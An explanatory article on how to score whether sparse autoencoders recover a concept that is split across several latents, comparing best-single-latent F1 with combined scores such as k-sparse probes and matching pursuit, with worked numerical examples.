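# Scoring whether an interpretability method recovers a concept spread across several learned features

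## How one concept comes to be spread over several learned features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers use to analyse the internal activity of larger ones, such as language models. An SAE represents each snapshot of that activity using a few active units out of thousands. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person would recognise, such as "this word begins with L". To test this, they choose a concept whose presence they can check on every input and see whether the SAE has recovered it. Often, several units each cover part of the concept and no single unit covers all of it. Researchers disagree about how to score that outcome, and the same result can get a poor score under one rule and a perfect score under another.

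### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model turns each token in a text (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which each layer of the model updates. Reading the vector number by number rarely works, because a single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different features then have to overlap.

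An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector a by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU operation):

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, as researchers call the learned units. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector by adding up the latents' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant c:

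â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

A latent's activation measures how much the latent is used on a given input, and its direction specifies what it contributes (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*). The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low, but that count provides almost no training signal because small changes to the network usually don't change it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give this as the reason for penalising the sum of activations instead. They add that researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise, an SAE could shrink all its activations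 and lengthen its directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without reducing the number of active latents. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input.

This loss is lower when a few active latents give an accurate reconstruction. It has no term for whether a latent matches a human concept, so any such match is a by-product.

Two numbers, width and L0, describe the size and sparsity of the result. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small at widths from 768 to 98,304. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and it is much smaller than the width. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, includes one with about 16,000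 latents and an L0 of 59, so fewer than one latent in 250 is active on a typical token.

Older papers use "feature" both for the learned units and for the properties those units are meant to capture. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call a unit of the SAE a latent, and use "feature" for an idealised concept in the model that a latent may or may not represent. Without this distinction, it is hard to say that one feature is spread across four latents.

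### Comparing a latent with a label

To test for a concept, researchers need inputs that a person or a rule has labeled for whether the concept is present. For "begins with L", the rule is spelling. They then reduce each latent to a yes-or-no signal, counting it as firing if its activation is above zero. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for SAEs trained on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They discard the strength of the activation because they consider a latent that encodes several concepts at different strengths to be poorly disentangled.

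The latent is now a classifier, and the standard measures for classifiers apply:

- Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. If it fires 200 times and 150 of those inputs have the concept, precision is 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the concept's cases that the latent catches. If the concept occurs 300 times and the latent fires on 150 of them, recall is 0.5.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this case it is 0.6.

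Researchers prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to a plain average because it stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose that 4% of words begin with L and a latent fires on every word. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.04, so the plain average is 0.52 but F1 is about 0.08. Accuracy would be even more misleading, since a latent that never fires would be right on 96% of the words.

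How a latent trades precision against recall depends partly on how its SAE was tuned. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that latents tend to be precise but miss many cases when L0 is low, and to catch most cases but also fire on many inputs where the concept is absent when L0 is high. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reproduced this trade-off on synthetic data built from 16,384 ground-truth features, so the experimenters know exactly which features are active on each input. For a real language model, the true features are unknown, so researchers have to rely on human labels instead.

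### Splitting, absorption, components and duplicates

A concept can end up in several latents in different ways, and the differences matter for scoring.

In splitting, several latents each cover some of a concept's cases. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another for tokens that begin with a capital L, rather than a single latent for the letter. Leask and colleagues describe a similar case, where a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters) in a smaller SAE was replaced in a larger one by separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, mention separate latents for commas and question marks with no general latent for punctuation. Many authors use the word "splitting" only when comparing a narrow dictionary with a wide one, but the pattern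 is just as visible within one dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe it as several nearly disjoint sets of inputs that together cover a broader set. The sets stay nearly disjoint because any overlap would make more latents active at once, which would reduce sparsity.

In absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. In a study of first-letter spelling, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction carries the "begins with S" information along with everything else about the word. Cao and colleagues describe a similar case, a latent for female names that would fire on every such name except "Lily". These exceptions follow no rule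 a person would guess, and someone who looked only at the inputs on which the S latent fires most strongly would not notice them.

A general latent can also miss cases that are covered by a latent that is not strictly a special case of it. In an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent closest to "begins with s" missed 682 tokens that begin with s. A latent for the fragment "st" accounted for 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which does not begin with s.

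By contrast, when an SAE separates a concept into component properties, each latent covers something broader than the concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", a label from bird photographs. An SAE may have one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Neither matches the label well, though together they contain what it describes.

Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, and would need only one, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine. Either dictionary splits some reasonable concept across several latents. With six latents, "blue square" is split across two, and with nine, "blue" is split across the latents for blue circles, blue squares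 and blue triangles.

Near-duplicates are latents whose directions almost coincide. Barez and colleagues list weak sparsity pressure and unbalanced training data among the causes. Near-duplicates do not seem very common in language models. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In SAEs for Inception-v1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents had neighbours this close.

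Two latents with the same direction are easy to score if they also fire on the same inputs, because each one captures the whole concept. But several latents could all write the same "begins with L" direction while each fires on its own group of words. They would count as duplicates if compared by direction, but as a split if compared by firing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that the answer to its title depends on whether one compares directions, firing patterns, effects on the model's output or verbal explanations.

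### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

A short calculation from Chanin and colleagues shows that the training loss rewards absorption. Let s and w be orthogonal unit vectors, where s is the direction for "begins with S" and w is the direction for the word "short". The model's activation is s + w on "short" and, for simplicity, just s on every other word that begins with S.

The natural solution has one latent for each direction. On "short", both fire with activation 1, and the decoder adds s and w. In the absorbing solution, the S latent's encoder direction is s − w. On "short", it computes (s − w)·(s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent does not fire. The "short" latent fires with activation 1 and its decoder direction is now s + w, so the decoder still returns s + w.

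| Input | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Any other S word | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Reconstruction is perfect in both columns. If "short" makes up a share p of the inputs and other S words a share q, the expected penalty falls from 2p + q to p + q. With p at 1% and q at 6%, it falls from 0.08 to 0.07. Every partial step from the first solution to the second also lowers the penalty.

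Shi and colleagues point out two limits of the argument. It compares solutions within a single family, so it does not prove that the best solution overall absorbs, and it lets directions have any length. The second limit is mild. The merged direction s + w has length √2, so if the SAE must keep its directions at length one, the "short" latent has to fire at about 1.41 to compensate. Absorption then lowers the penalty on "short" from 2 to about 1.41, a smaller saving than when directions can have any length.

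Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside another, more common one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair, in which the common feature's latent does not fire when both are present. It still recovered the other two features. Absorption was weaker when only 95% of the rarer feature's occurrences were alongside the common one. The common feature's latent then still fired when both were present, but at about two thirds of its usual strength.

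### Four latents for one letter

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 words, 400 begin with L. A dictionary contains four latents that each fire on a different 100 of those 400 words and on nothing else.

Each latent has a precision of 1, because it never fires wrongly, and a recall of 100/400 = 0.25. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. All four tie for best latent, so a score that credits the concept with its best single latent gives 0.4. Now join latents by the rule "any of them fires":

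| Latents joined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A set of latents has no combined score until someone chooses a rule for joining them, and that choice matters as much as the number of latents. Zhang and colleagues join latents by "all of them fire". These four would never all fire together, so recall would be zero. For "striped belly", though, that rule is the better choice. Suppose a set of photographs includes 300 with stripes somewhere, 500 with a visible belly, and 100 with both, all of them striped bellies. If one latent fires on all the stripes and another on all the bellies, the stripes latent alone has an F1 of 0.5. Joining the two by "any fires" lowers F1 to 0.25, because the pair fires on 700 photographs and only 100 of them show striped bellies. Joining them by "all fire"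 raises it to 1.0. Klotz and colleagues use "striped belly" to motivate the "any fires" rule, but on these numbers the example is an odd fit for that rule.

The four L latents can be given two scores, and the disagreement is over which one describes the dictionary. The score is 0.4 if only one latent is watched, because that misses 300 of the 400 words. It is 1.0 for anyone who knows which four latents to watch, because together they separate the L words from the rest without error. With either score, some researchers would also want to measure how the concept is divided, which here is into four equal parts with no overlap.

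## The case for scoring the single best feature

People mostly use an SAE one latent at a time. A researcher names a latent after reading the inputs that activate it. An engineer who wants an alert when a topic comes up monitors one latent. Someone explaining an output attributes parts of it to individual latents, and someone trying to change the output turns a latent up or down. All of them need a single latent that can stand for the concept. On this view, 0.4 is the right score for the four L latents, because the perfect classifier they form together doesn't help someone who has only one of them.

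In *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) support scoring the single best latent when the goal is human interpretability, for which they consider one latent per concept ideal. They accept that a concept may be spread over several latents when the goal is to understand how the model represents it. They ran their concept-detection test with one, two and five latents and focused on the results for one.

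### Single units before SAEs

The practice is older than SAEs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored the individual units of image classifiers. Each unit produces a map of its activation across an image. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all places in the dataset, and marked the regions above it. They then compared these regions with those that people had labelled with a concept such as "lamp". The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit with an IoU above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

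An experiment by Bau and colleagues is still among the best arguments for scoring units singly. They randomly rotated the activation space of a layer with 256 units, so that every new unit was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation can be undone, so the layer lost no information, yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A linear classifier that can combine all 256 units would do equally well before and after, so the change shows up only when units are scored one at a time. Bau and colleagues knew that concepts often align with combinations of units, but they scored single units because they wanted to measure how well the layer separates concepts rather than how much information it contains.

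The IoU threshold of 0.04 was low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the choice has no stated justification, and that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only 0.30. Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08, and 0.30 to about 0.46. The scores are low partly because the marked area is fixed at 0.5%: if a concept covers 5% of the image area, a unit that marks 0.5% of it cannot get an IoU much above 0.1. Human raters also accepted more of the labels than the IoU figures would suggest. In the last layer tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written.

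According to the 2023 critique, overlap also does not show whether the network uses a unit for the concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) had partly tested this by removing units one at a time. The four units whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts detected things that are prominent in pictures of ski resorts. The same study found more than one unit for "airplane" and for "head", so there was already evidence that a concept can be divided among several units.

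### Computing the best-latent F1

For SAEs, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a threshold t and count a latent as firing when its activation is above t.
2. Compute the F1 of those firings against the labels.
3. Repeat this for every latent and every candidate threshold on one part of the data, and keep the pair with the highest F1.
4. Compute the F1 of that pair on data that played no part in the choice, and report this number.

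*InterPLM* (2024), which applies SAEs to a protein language model, follows this procedure closely. It rescales the activations, tries thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, chooses the latent for each concept on validation data, and reports that latent's F1 on test data. Klotz and colleagues fix the threshold t at zero. Work on models that play board games takes its labels from the board position and calls the same idea "coverage".

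The choice of threshold can affect the score as much as the choice of latent. In the earlier set of 10,000 words, 400 begin with L. If a latent fires on 380 of these and, mostly weakly, on 1,140 other words, then at a threshold of zero its precision is 380/1,520 = 0.25, its recall is 0.95, and its F1 is about 0.40. If a threshold of 0.5 keeps 360 of the L words and only 40 of the others, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. At a threshold of zero, this latent scores about the same as one that never fires on other words but misses three quarters of the L words.

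The held-out data in step 4 guard against chance matches, which are a serious problem when the search covers tens of thousands of latents. Suppose a concept occurs in 10 of 1,000 inputs, and a dictionary has 65,536 latents, each firing at random on 1% of inputs. About seven latents will fire on three or more of the 10 cases by chance, giving each an F1 of roughly 0.26. On fresh data, their expected F1 is about 0.01.

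A large dictionary keeps some advantage even on fresh data. Even a latent with random weights responds to something in the model's activations, and the more latents there are, the more likely it is that one responds to something correlated with the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore compute the same score for an untrained SAE and subtract it.

### The probe with one latent

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a classifier in place of a fixed threshold. They collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels for properties that they expected a good SAE to find, such as sentiment. For each dataset they fitted a separate logistic classifier to every latent:

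p = σ(wz + b)

Here z is the latent's value, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. This is a k-sparse probe with k = 1, and the score for a dataset is the lowest prediction loss that any latent achieves.

The probe outputs "yes" when wz + b is above zero. If w is positive, that happens when z is above −b/w, so fitting the probe amounts to learning a threshold. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that the probe therefore does not penalise a latent for firing more often than it should. The latent with 1,140 weak false firings would score well, because the probe can learn a threshold above them. This is fair for an engineer setting up an alarm, who can also choose a threshold, but too lenient for someone attributing outputs to latents, since the weak firings still add the latent's direction to the reconstruction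 on 1,140 words where it does not belong. *SPARC* (2025) avoids this leniency by training the probe only on whether each latent fires.

Gao and colleagues are lenient in a second way, because their z is the latent's value before a Top-K SAE discards all but the k largest. Zhang and colleagues found that when absorption keeps a first-letter latent from firing in these SAEs, its value is usually still positive but too small to be among the k largest. A probe that uses the earlier value can therefore credit the latent with cases where users would see no activation.

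How a test selects its latent also matters. Gao and colleagues try all of them. Karvonen and colleagues save time by first picking the latent whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the concept. This can pick the wrong latent if the activations aren't rescaled. A latent that fires at strength 20 on a quarter of the L words averages 5 over all of them, so it is chosen over a latent that fires at strength 2 on every L word and nowhere else. *SPARC* shortlists the 20 latents that fire on the most positive examples, which favours latents that fire on nearly everything.

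Scores from the one-latent probe are close together. On a test set in which half the words begin with L, one of the four clean L latents would reach an accuracy of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Karvonen and colleagues report that single channels of the raw activation vector average 0.65 on their tasks at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin ran the same test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer and got an average of 0.722. The runs varied enough that a gap of less than 0.035 between two SAEs, each tested once, could be noise. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, lowers that threshold to 0.004.

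### One unit per concept

All of these scores rest on the assumption that a concept should have its own latent. Zhang and Wang try to derive this from the purpose of SAEs. They want a dictionary to supply units to which people can attribute a model's behaviour. Tokens are poor units for this because, when an output is attributed to the token "Socrates", the model may have been responding to the name, the subject of the sentence or the capital letter. Units are useful for explanation only if different concepts lead to different units.

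They describe the ideal as a pair of mappings between the set of units and the set of concepts. A mapping is injective if it never sends two things to the same place, and surjective if it leaves nothing at the destination unused. Four of their five criteria follow:

| Mapping | Condition | Meaning | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units to concepts | Injective | No two units share a concept | Non-redundancy |
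| Units to concepts | Surjective | Every concept has a unit | Completeness |
| Concepts to units | Injective | No two concepts share a unit | Monosemanticity |
| Concepts to units | Surjective | Every unit has a concept | No dead units |

The fifth, per-input sparsity, has a separate rationale. An explanation that lists a thousand active units is unreadable even if each unit is clear.

The four L latents are monosemantic, since each fires only on L words. But they fail the non-redundancy test, because the first mapping sends all four to "begins with L". In this framework, splitting a concept across several latents is a defect of the dictionary, even when each latent is fine on its own.

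I find the derivation less conclusive than it looks, and so might anyone who works through the definitions.

The word "mapping" builds in much of the result, because a mapping from concepts to units gives each concept exactly one unit by definition. The verdict also depends on the list of concepts. If the list had a separate, narrower concept for each of the four groups of L words, the same latents would match it one to one. Zhang and Wang recognise this dependence. A dictionary with more latents than the layer has concepts must leave some unused or assign several to one concept, and one with fewer must omit or merge concepts. They concede that it is hard to certify that the number of latents is right for a real language model.

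### What the most active latents are like

Non-redundancy and monosemanticity are properties of single latents or pairs, so a score for a whole dictionary needs some way of adding them up. Most tests count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang object that a few latents do much of the work, and they measure this with dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on an input:

dominance of latent i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + …)

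In the median SAE, the 10 latents that fire most often, out of thousands, supply 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs, they supply over 30%.

The interpretability test used 80 latents from each SAE, 20 from each quarter of a ranking by average dominance. A language model saw 20 text passages on which a latent fired strongly and wrote an explanation of at most 15 words. It then used the explanation to rank three new passages by how strongly the latent fires on them. The score is the share of rankings that were perfect, which would be about 17% by guessing. The test used ranking rather than a yes-or-no question because a rare latent may not fire on any passage in a random sample. In that case, a model that always answers "does not fire" would get a perfect score even with a wrong explanation.

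Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap is small and varies by SAE design. It was about five points for Top-K SAEs and not significant for two of the seven designs. On average, it persisted with longer explanations, with different language models, and among latents that fire equally often. In 71 of 105 SAEs trained on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, where no language model has to judge anything, the dominant latents were significantly less specific to one concept.

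The redundancy result is more directly relevant to divided concepts. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. This test would miss a concept divided among latents with dissimilar directions. In the median SAE, the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per latent as the average.

One SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M has a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times, but the cosine similarity of their directions was 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word by a similar amount. An explanation based on whichever latent fired would present this one effect as two.

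These findings support the concern for single latents, but they also show a weakness in the best-latent score. The score uses the latent that best matches a concept, however little that latent contributes, so a dictionary can get a perfect score while its dominant latents remain hard to interpret. Dominance only measures a latent's share of activation, and a latent with a large share may not have a large effect on the model's output.

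### Absent or divided

Klotz and colleagues object that one-latent matching may give a concept a low score even though several latents together encode it fully. For example, the best latent for words beginning with L can score 0.4 when four latents each fire on a different quarter of those words and on nothing else. It can also score 0.4 when the dictionary has no latent for L and the nearest match fires on 600 words, 200 of which begin with L (precision 1/3, recall 1/2).

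A defender of the score can reply that both dictionaries are equally unusable for anyone who works with single latents. Neither has a latent reliable enough to label "begins with L". An alarm built on one latent would miss 300 of the 400 L words in the first dictionary and 200 in the second. Zeroing one latent would also fail to remove the concept completely, because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, that requires finding all the latents that represent it.

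The reply holds for removal and for alarms that must catch every case, but not for uses that need precision more than recall. Someone collecting examples of L words can trust every firing of a clean latent that covers a quarter of them, whereas two in three firings of the other latent are false. For steering, too, Karvonen and colleagues observe that turning up a few key latents may be enough to change a model's behaviour even when many latents share the concept. A user who finds one of the four clean latents can also look for the other three, whereas a user with the other latent has no clean latents to find.

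Developers need the distinction even more, because the two faults may call for opposite fixes. A missing concept is a reason to try a wider dictionary, but a concept split across several latents may be a reason not to. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse with width in every design they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. However, width does not always hurt single latents. In the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, the one-latent probe generally improved as the number of latents grew.

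Some low scores reflect a geometric limit that training can't remove. A latent in a ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that one such latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. In their synthetic data, a concept surrounded by others had a best-latent F1 of 0.405 in one ReLU SAE, and requiring seven latents to all fire raised it to 0.887. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five latents raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. But tench was the easiest class in that dataset for a linear classifier to separate, so the low single-latent score probably wasn't due to geometry. A good single latent was probably possible, but training hadn't produced it.

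When a concept is spread across several latents, changing the type of SAE often yields a single latent that scores better. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 image and text concepts, and in ReLU SAEs 13 of them got their best score from several latents. When they included Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single Top-K latent. Requiring one good latent was therefore reasonable for most of these concepts.

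The demand that a single latent capture a concept is harder to justify when the label combines several things. The model may represent "begins with L" as "capital L or lowercase l". Chanin imitated this on synthetic data by testing SAEs on single ground-truth features and on logical combinations of two or three. When each task was a single feature, the accuracy of the one-latent probe had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The correlation was 0.48 when each task was a combination. A low score also matters less to researchers who use SAEs to discover concepts that nobody listed in advance, as Peng and colleagues recommend.

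## The case for scoring the best combined set of features

Some researchers treat a dictionary of latents as a vocabulary. English has no single word for "striped belly", but two words express it exactly. Likewise, these researchers count a concept as recovered when a few latents express it together. On this view, the four L latents should score 1.0.

One argument for the view is that latents can represent more concepts if they are used in combination. If every concept needs its own latent, 1,000 latents can represent at most 1,000 concepts, but the limit rises to 500,500 if a concept may use either one latent or a pair (1,000 single latents plus 499,500 pairs). Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this limit. Many pairs of latents will never fire together or mean anything jointly, but some reuse clearly makes sense. Klotz and colleagues give the example of the bird labels "yellow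 head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", which could share one latent for yellow and differ in the latents for body parts.

If an SAE's latents work like a vocabulary, they should also combine to express concepts that were absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on photographs from nine classes and leaving out a tenth, tench. They then used labelled photographs of tench to look for latents that detect it. In Top-K SAEs, the best combination reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when the training data included tench. In ReLU SAEs, the corresponding scores were 0.74 and 0.87, and the combination missed 39% of the tench but made few false detections. The results support the vocabulary view, but they also mean a high combined score doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept from its training data.

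Combining units is older than the current work on SAEs. In Net2Vec (2018), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi studied the kind of image classifiers that Network Dissection had scored unit by unit. They learned a weighted combination of a layer's units for each concept and found that most concepts needed several units.

### Probes with several latents

The most common combined-set score for language models is the k-sparse probe with k above 1. It extends the one-latent classifier to a weighted sum:

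p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b)

The usual procedure ranks the latents by the same difference in average activation used to pick the latent at k = 1, and keeps the top k. It then fits the weights and the offset b by logistic regression on training examples and measures accuracy on other examples. If a latent's weight is negative, its firing counts as evidence against the concept.

The number k sets how many latents a concept can be spread across before the score drops. On a test set where half the words begin with L, the four clean latents give an accuracy of 0.625 at k = 1, 0.75 at k = 2, 0.875 at k = 3 and 1.0 at k = 4. If k equals the width of the dictionary, the probe is an ordinary linear classifier on all the latents, and its accuracy no longer shows whether the concept is concentrated in a few latents. Benchmarks therefore report accuracy at small values of k, typically 1, 2 and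 5.

Ranking latents one by one can select a redundant set when k is above 1. Two latents that fire on the same L words will both rank high, although the second adds nothing to the first. A latent that fires on the remaining L words may rank lower and be left out.

The newer version of the test with 113 datasets, called sae-probes, also adds a penalty on the sizes of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents towards zero. The strength of the penalty comes from cross-validation: the procedure repeatedly fits the probe on part of the training data, checks it on the rest, and keeps the strength that works best. Chanin ran both versions five times on each of four public SAEs and obtained these average accuracies:

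| Language model and SAE width | Five datasets, k = 1 / 2 / 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 / 2 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | 0.722 / 0.773 / 0.852 | 0.763 / 0.780 / 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | 0.756 / 0.804 / 0.871 | 0.763 / 0.782 / 0.806 |
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 | 0.700 / 0.776 / 0.822 | 0.690 / 0.704 / 0.724 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 | 0.782 / 0.825 / 0.869 | 0.742 / 0.758 / 0.785 |

Going from one latent to five adds 9 to 13 points on the five datasets but only 3 to 4 points in sae-probes. The same dictionary can therefore seem to divide concepts heavily or hardly at all, depending on the test. I suspect the choice of tasks explains most of the gap. The five datasets cover languages, topics and professions, and a text can indicate a category such as "this biography describes a doctor" in many different ways. But the two versions also fit their probes differently, so the tasks may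 not explain the whole gap.

### Building a set one latent at a time

Klotz and colleagues wanted a combined score that works on yes-or-no firings and doesn't fill up with redundant latents. Trying every set is impractical. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has about 11 billion sets of three, and the search would have to be repeated for every concept. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, adds one latent at a time and looks only at what the set still misses:

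1. List all the inputs that have the concept. This list is the residual, the cases still to catch. The set of latents starts empty.
2. Compare every latent's firings with the residual and take the latent with the highest F-beta score.
3. Remove from the residual every case on which this latent fires.
4. Join the latent to the set by "or", so that the set now fires whenever any of its members does.
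5. Compute the F1 of the set's firings against the original labels. If F1 has not risen, drop the new latent and stop. Otherwise keep it and return to step 2, until the set has k latents.

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable balance between precision and recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score equals F1 at β = 1, and a smaller β gives precision more weight. Klotz and colleagues recommend a β of at most 1 because later latents can catch cases that an earlier one misses, but they can't remove its false firings. Joining latents by "or" can only add firings, so one imprecise latent permanently lowers the precision of the set.

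With β = 0.5, their default, the method handles the four L latents as follows:

| Round | L words still to catch | F-beta of the chosen latent | F1 of the set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By a fifth round, every example of the concept would already be detected, so no latent could raise F1 and the method would stop. With the default limit of k = 3, it stops after the third round, at an F1 of 0.86.

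The choice of β matters when the dictionary contains a broad, imprecise latent. Suppose a fifth latent fires on 320 of the 400 L words, 80 from each quarter, and on 480 other words. It has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.53, compared with an F1 of 0.40 for a clean latent. With β = 1, the method selects the broad latent first and cannot remove its 480 false firings by adding other latents. F1 reaches 0.58 after three latents and 0.63 after all five. With β = 0.5, the broad latent scores only 0.44 in the first round, compared with 0.63 for a clean one, so the method selects the four clean latents and reaches a score of 1.0.

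Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern on real data. With β = 1, the first latent already gave a fairly high score, but adding more latents soon stopped improving it. Lower values of β gave lower scores at first and needed larger sets, but they reached higher scores in the end.

Step 3 is what keeps redundant latents out. Without it, one could simply join the k latents with the highest individual F1, and Klotz and colleagues tried this too. For a Matryoshka SAE on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, the simple method's score at k = 10 fell to 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048. Matching pursuit held at 0.34 and 0.40. (These scores are net of a correction for chance matches.)

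The stopping rule tests only the latent that came first in step 2. If that latent fails to raise F1, the search ends, even if the runner-up would have helped. In practice, the limit k may matter more. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents on bird photographs, half of the 312 labels used at most five, and very few used more than ten. Scores improved little beyond three latents, so they set the limit at three. They regard a set of more than ten as a sign that the SAE hasn't properly learned the concept.

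### Three latents against one

In their main experiment, Klotz and colleagues compared sets of up to three latents with the single best latent. They used COCO, with labels for 80 kinds of object, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 labels for features such as bill shape and breast colour. They turned each photograph into a vector with two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, then trained four types of SAE (JumpReLU, Top-K, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on these vectors at six widths from 128 to 4,096.

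Sets of three scored higher than single latents for every type of SAE on both collections, and β = 0.5 generally gave the best results. The advantage on the bird photographs was larger with DINOv2 than with CLIP, because the single-latent scores for DINOv2 were low at every width. In one COCO example with a dictionary of 256 latents, three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the single latent for "horse" showed horses, and the fourth showed a dog. The top four photographs for the set all showed horses.

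Part of this advantage is automatic. With β = 1, matching pursuit starts from the latent with the best F1 and keeps another only if F1 rises, so three latents can never score below one on the data used for the search. More latents also mean more chances to match the labels by luck. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same search on the untrained SAE and subtract its score, which adjusts for the luck involved in choosing a given number of latents. The advantage of sets remained after this correction, which makes it much better evidence than the uncorrected gap.

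As expected, the untrained score rose steadily with width for both image models and both collections. Probes need a similar baseline. When Chanin replaced the weights of a Gemma Scope SAE with random ones, keeping its L0 about the same, a five-latent probe still reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE.

Subtracting the untrained SAE's score lowers the highest score a trained SAE can get. A perfect trained SAE gets 0.7 if its untrained counterpart scores 0.3, but a wider one gets only 0.6 if its untrained counterpart scores 0.4. Dividing the corrected score by its maximum possible value would remove this penalty on wide dictionaries.

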